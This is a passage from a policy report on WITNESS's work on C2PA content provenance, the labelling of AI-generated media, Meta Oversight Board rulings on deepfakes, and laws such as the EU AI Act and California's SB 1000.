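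The demands that would bind companies were less successful. C2PA "strongly encouraged" toolmakers to let people control what goes into a record, but did not require it. Its advice on consent and privacy settings is also optional. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) warns that companies could even cite such advice as evidence that they had dealt with human rights. WITNESS had also proposed an independent body to investigate harmful products and recommend that C2PA revoke their certificates, but in June 2025 this was still only a concept. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory also thought it was too early to know whether the harms assessment would affect companies' priorities.

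A tool can therefore comply with the standard whether it protects the activist or, through its developer's carelessness, puts her name in every file.

### The case against relying on signed records

Footage without a record of where it came from may come to look suspicious. C2PA says a missing record is no reason to distrust a file, since people can have good reasons not to make one. But the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, points out that missing C2PA data can still count against a file.

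A simple calculation supports the worry. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, and no fake has a valid record from a camera. If 10% of the genuine clips have a record, 11% of the clips without one are fake. If 90% have a record, that share rises to 53%. A sensible viewer would therefore grow more suspicious of clips without records as the standard spread, whatever C2PA advised. The genuine clips without records would also come disproportionately from people with old phones or reasons to hide.

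WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) accepts that this split is coming. Old footage will never have records, and people who run open-source AI tools can avoid making them. WITNESS therefore asks courts and platforms to treat provenance as one sign of authenticity among several. This is good advice for a judge with time to look at other evidence, but it will do less for somebody scrolling through a feed. WITNESS also wants records to cover how somebody made a file, not who made it.

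Governments could also require people to attach their identity to their media. C2PA's standard is voluntary, but C2PA can't stop a legislature from requiring identity. WITNESS's 2026 report describes a law under which journalists must register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. Such a law would need no change to the specification, which already lets users attach their identity because some legitimate users want to.

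Cryptography can partly protect people who film. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents abuses and wants to show only that she works for a particular news agency. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her, since a government could then force it to. Paquin describes approaches ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. They would protect her from a hostile government that obtained the file, but not from one that banned anonymous signing.

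Small groups also have trouble becoming signers. Earlier versions of the standard let a program sign on behalf of an organisation that was on no list. Since version 2.0, only hardware and software with certificates under C2PA's trust list can make trusted records. C2PA concedes that this may raise barriers for small organisations, but it points to free software libraries and says it wants to cooperate with such groups. The restriction has a reason, since a stranger learns very little from an unknown maker's signature. But it moved the standard away from what WITNESS had asked for in 2020, which was a list open to non-commercial and open-source projects.

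Using a specialist app can also reveal who filmed. In one of WITNESS's scenarios, a rights group removes its name from footage shot in a conflict zone but signs the footage with the same uncommon tool that it uses openly elsewhere. The state matches the tool's signature to the group's public archive and works out who was there. The group would be harder to identify if it used an ordinary phone model with millions of users, so activists may have to choose between greater anonymity and an app whose makers share their priorities.

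A valid signature can also be misleading. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that the Z6III camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image the camera had not authenticated. Revocation was the right response, but it penalised photographers who had done nothing wrong. An attack on a certificate authority could do more damage. Hypha's *Who took this photo?* describes how hackers broke into one, DigiNotar, in 2011 and used fraudulent certificates to impersonate Google and spy on Iranians.

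Neal Krawetz, who runs the image-analysis site FotoForensics, is one of the standard's most persistent critics. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with ten others, concludes that journalists and courts should not yet rely on C2PA. This is a stronger objection than that of WITNESS, which worries mainly about what happens to people if the system works and everyone uses it. Golaszewski and colleagues doubt that it works well enough. The safest course for the activist is to keep the original file and the names of witnesses, even when her phone has signed everything.

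### Adoption in 2026

Companies have been quick to adopt the standard, at least formally. C2PA's members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and by March 2025 YouTube, LinkedIn and Adobe had started to use Content Credentials. C2PA opened a programme to certify products that June. Version 2.3 of the specification extended the records to live video and plain text, and C2PA has since released version 2.4. New labelling laws in the European Union and California don't name C2PA, but AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* predicts that many companies will use it to comply, and reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated they will adopt it.

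The public depends on platforms to display this information. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description. The test predates the new laws, so some platforms may do better now.

The AI companies' commitments will mainly help people identify synthetic media from companies that cooperate. An activist who wants to prove that her clip is real needs a phone that signs the footage without identifying her and a messaging app that preserves the record of where it came from. Labelling AI output and certifying editing software won't give her either of these.

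## Pressing companies and governments for rules

Companies decide how phones and messaging apps handle provenance records, so WITNESS lobbies companies and the governments that regulate them. It argues that viewers can't reliably spot fakes and shouldn't have to, so the duty should fall on the businesses that build AI models, sell tools that use them, or distribute what people make with those tools.

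Gregory made this argument at a TED event in November 2023, drawing on the Force's cases, according to WITNESS's *Sam Gregory on AI and Trust at TED Democracy* (2023). He had already given American senators a more detailed version on 12 September, in his written testimony to a subcommittee on consumer protection, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Gregory, 2023). He wrote that people often ask him how to spot an AI image, for example by looking for distorted hands. He discourages such tips because the flaws are temporary.

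Gregory proposed that everyone in the chain, including developers and platforms, help disclose AI-generated content. A developer can put an invisible mark in everything its model produces, but viewers benefit only if platforms check for the mark and display the result. He also wanted developers to document their models, test them before release and submit to outside audits.

He asked the senators to consult the communities that AI affects and to standardise disclosure for AI-made content, while leaving provenance records for other media voluntary. He also asked them to forbid systems that include personal data in these records by default, and to pass a comprehensive privacy law that gives people a way to keep their work out of AI training data. Finally, he asked them to support both detection research and tools that show the public where media comes from.

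Congress later passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Gregory had told the senators about sexual deepfakes, but none of his five requests was for a takedown law.

### The Haifa video

Some of the rules WITNESS has worked on are voluntary. It took part in Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media, a framework from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups. The framework covers labels that viewers can see and signals that only software can read, and it divides responsibility for them among the people who build, use and distribute AI tools. Its effect is hard to measure because a company that follows it might have done the same anyway.

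WITNESS's efforts to press Meta through its Oversight Board are better documented. Meta set up the Board as an independent body to review the company's decisions about posts. Meta must obey a ruling on a particular post, but it can reject the Board's wider recommendations as long as it replies within 60 days. Outsiders can comment on pending cases, and WITNESS has done so repeatedly.

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of wrecked buildings, supposedly in the Israeli city of Haifa. It got more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), six users reported the video nine times. Meta's software also sent it to outside fact-checkers that day, but neither they nor Meta's staff reviewed it. Meta could automatically label only still images as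 AI-made. For video, it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, which a page posing as a news source had little reason to do.

In March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label. The Board also made seven recommendations, which mattered more than the ruling because the ruling came too late to help anyone who saw the post. Meta had already disabled three accounts behind the page after the Board asked about them, and the video had disappeared with the page.

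Meta replied on 8 May. It declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*. It agreed in part to display Content Credentials more widely, improve its detection tools and mark the output of its own AI tools. It said it would assess whether it could apply high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for users who don't disclose AI. Meta said it already followed the remaining recommendation, to stop depending on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation.

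In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Mansour, the Board's co-chair, called Meta's refusal to write separate rules a missed opportunity and noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. He also reported that Meta had carried out 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, at least in part, so it may still act on a recommendation after giving a vague reply.

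Content Credentials alone might not have exposed the Haifa video. It apparently came from TikTok, and the Oversight Board accepts that users can easily strip a file's metadata. A human reviewer would probably have done better, because unrealistic white birds flew through the scene and several commenters had already said it was AI.

WITNESS had commented on the case in December 2025. Its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025) drew on its regional consultations and the Force's work during the war. The Board cited WITNESS by name on one point, that internet blackouts had left a gap that AI-made media quickly filled. WITNESS later said that the recommendations on provenance and detection "reflect frameworks" it had promoted for years.

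That is a fair claim of agreement, but it is weak evidence that the submission influenced the Board. The citation shows that the Board found the submission useful as evidence about the war. But the Board also received five other comments, commissioned its own research, and had criticised Meta's labels in earlier cases, so it may have made the same recommendations without the submission.

### Political fakes and the cost of labels

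On 7 May 2026, WITNESS commented on another case, about an eight-second video that appeared to show the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar complaining about campaign robocalls. The video was posted on Facebook in November 2025, before the election that made Magyar prime minister. According to WITNESS, the Board ended its review because the video was no longer online, so there was no ruling.

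A ruling would have been useful, because labels can do the most damage to legitimate speech when they are applied to political videos. A label can ruin a joke, or make viewers suspect an honest video in which AI only cleaned up the sound. On Meta's platforms, a high-risk label can also trigger a warning when people try to share the post, so the label may reduce the post's audience even though Meta doesn't demote the post.

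WITNESS shares some of this concern. Gregory told the senators that AI satire was protected speech, and that a label should describe how somebody made a video without implying that it was deceptive. The Board also held that misleading people is not alone a good enough reason to restrict expression, and it chose to label the Haifa video rather than remove it. Some members wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such posts as well.

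The label is hard to design. If Meta labels only posts that might seriously deceive the public, its staff have to judge which posts those are, and they will sometimes get satire wrong. If it labels everything that involves AI, it avoids that judgment, but the label soon tells viewers very little. Gregory pointed out that most of the audio and video people make and watch already involves AI.

### Sexual deepfakes and consent

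WITNESS is much stricter about sexual deepfakes. It objects to the use of a person's likeness without consent, whether or not anyone believes the image is real, so a "made with AI" label does not help the victim.

The Board's third case raised this issue. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a user complained that it was an AI impersonation of a friend, who had closed her account. Nobody at Meta reviewed the complaint until the Board took up the case. Meta then restricted the video to adults but left it up, because the woman had not reported it herself and Meta had no other sign that she was a real person.

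The Board overruled Meta on 23 June 2026. It found that AI-made impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default and ordered Meta to remove the video. WITNESS had argued for a similar presumption in a February comment published on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). WITNESS also made several requests that the Board did not adopt.

| What WITNESS wanted | What the Board recommended |
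|---|---|
| A presumption that realistic AI-made sexual images of identifiable people are non-consensual | A new signal of missing consent in Meta's rules, covering AI-made sexualised impersonation |
| A separate category for reporting such images | The same, available worldwide |
| Human review of every report | No recommendation, though it wanted dedicated review channels |
| Safeguards that stop AI tools from generating the images | No recommendation, though it supported the idea in its reasoning |
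| Policies that call the abuse gender-based violence | No recommendation, though it called the harm highly gendered |
| Design standards for smart glasses that can film people covertly | No recommendation |

The Board also recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report images for them, a measure that was not on WITNESS's list.

Others also made these arguments. The Board received 13 comments, and experts it consulted in March also suggested presuming non-consent. WITNESS complained that Meta had judged the video under its nudity rules, which don't consider consent, and the Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* also said that Meta had used the wrong policy. The decision doesn't name WITNESS, though it cites several comments only by number. In *Consent at the Centre*, WITNESS accurately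 says that the ruling "aligns with" its recommendations.

The evidence for WITNESS's influence is stronger in an earlier case. In a 2024 decision on explicit AI images of two women in public life, the Board recommended that Meta treat AI generation as a sign of missing consent. WITNESS says that the Board cited it twice in that decision and that its comment shaped the focus on consent. Two citations make this plausible, but the claim is WITNESS's own. The 2026 recommendation was narrower than the 2024 one, which the Board said Meta had never meaningfully carried out.

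Meta has not accepted the new version either. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated on 22 September, lists all three recommendations as under assessment and says the proposed consent signal isn't workable. Meta says that people sometimes willingly share AI-made images of themselves, and that removing these under its strict rules on intimate images would be disproportionate. It also worries that letting others report for a victim would invite false claims, because it can't easily check who has permission.

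Removing too much is a real danger. The Board acknowledged in 2024 that a presumption would sometimes lead to the removal of consensual images, but decided that the harm to victims mattered more. Short deadlines add to the danger because a platform with 48 hours to act, or 24 in India, has good reason to delete content before investigating it.

WITNESS recognises that some people, including sex workers, choose to use synthetic media of themselves. It asked for human review, and for platforms to publish their error rates and the results of appeals. But it would still presume there was no consent unless somebody produced "affirmative, verifiable consent". A sex worker might have to prove her identity to Meta to keep her own picture online, though WITNESS resists that kind of demand when it comes to provenance. WITNESS also rules out artistic exemptions for sexualised images of identifiable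 people, even public figures, so a realistic sexual satire of a president would get no protection.

The proposal also has a practical problem. WITNESS argues that enforcement shouldn't depend on proving that AI made an image, because detectors are unreliable, but its presumption applies only to AI-made images, so Meta would still need some way to identify them. WITNESS could avoid this by extending the presumption to all realistic sexual images of identifiable people, but that would put many more consensual pictures at risk.

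### Labelling laws and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes and other AI-made content. A code of practice is meant to turn these broad duties into practical guidance. WITNESS joined a working group on the code and submitted recommendations on its second draft. One part of the drafting dealt with how AI providers should make their output identifiable, and another dealt with how platforms and others who use AI should label deepfakes.

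This division of duties resembles the chain Gregory described to the Senate, but he told the senators that governments were already moving in that direction. WITNESS probably should not be credited with the approach, though its place in the working group gave it a chance to influence the details.

In the United States, WITNESS has tried to influence technical standards as well as laws. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was drafting standards on synthetic content, WITNESS's *Response to NIST’s AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (2025) recommended that it adopt evaluations like TRIED and require fairness audits. The response also recommended minimum levels of effectiveness for detectors in realistic conditions, which TRIED does not set.

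WITNESS's most detailed legal proposals concern SB 1000, a 2026 bill to revise California's AI Transparency Act. The bill widened the Act's coverage of AI systems and listed minor edits, such as cropping and resizing, that would not create a new duty to disclose. WITNESS (2026) supported the bill in a letter of 17 August but pointed out that cropping a file breaks the link to its Content Credentials, so a harmless edit could leave an AI-made picture with no valid disclosure. WITNESS proposed that an AI system that makes such an edit should write a new disclosure that links to the old one. It had found that failure to replace these records was among the most common ways that platforms lose them.

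The letter also addressed a dispute over open-source software. Under the bill, a company that licensed its AI model to others would have to end the licence of anyone who removed the disclosures. GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs objected that this was incompatible with open-source licensing. Relying on an analysis by the Software Freedom Conservancy, WITNESS replied that none of the AI systems the bill would cover were open source, and that existing open-source licences could accommodate such conditions.

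WITNESS is right that a duty to label achieves little if the next company can switch the labels off. Ending a licence is a limited remedy, though, because it doesn't delete a model that somebody has already downloaded. Gregory had also warned the Senate that small developers and open-source projects might not be able to build reliable invisible watermarks, and that this could strengthen the largest AI companies, a problem the letter doesn't address.

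The other main objection to such laws is privacy. WITNESS has long shared this concern, so Gregory wanted mandatory disclosure to cover only AI-made content and leave out personal data by default. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 1000 would have removed the Act's separate term for personal provenance data. That change would not necessarily have removed a protection, but WITNESS's letter proposed no safeguard for personal data. WITNESS says it has worked on such safeguards in California and New York, along with rules on disclosure and provenance.

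AI-made content is also hard to separate from other content in practice. California's list of minor edits does not include blurring a face. If an activist used a generative AI tool to hide a bystander in real footage of police violence, the video could end up with an AI disclosure. The police could then point to the disclosure and call the whole video fake.
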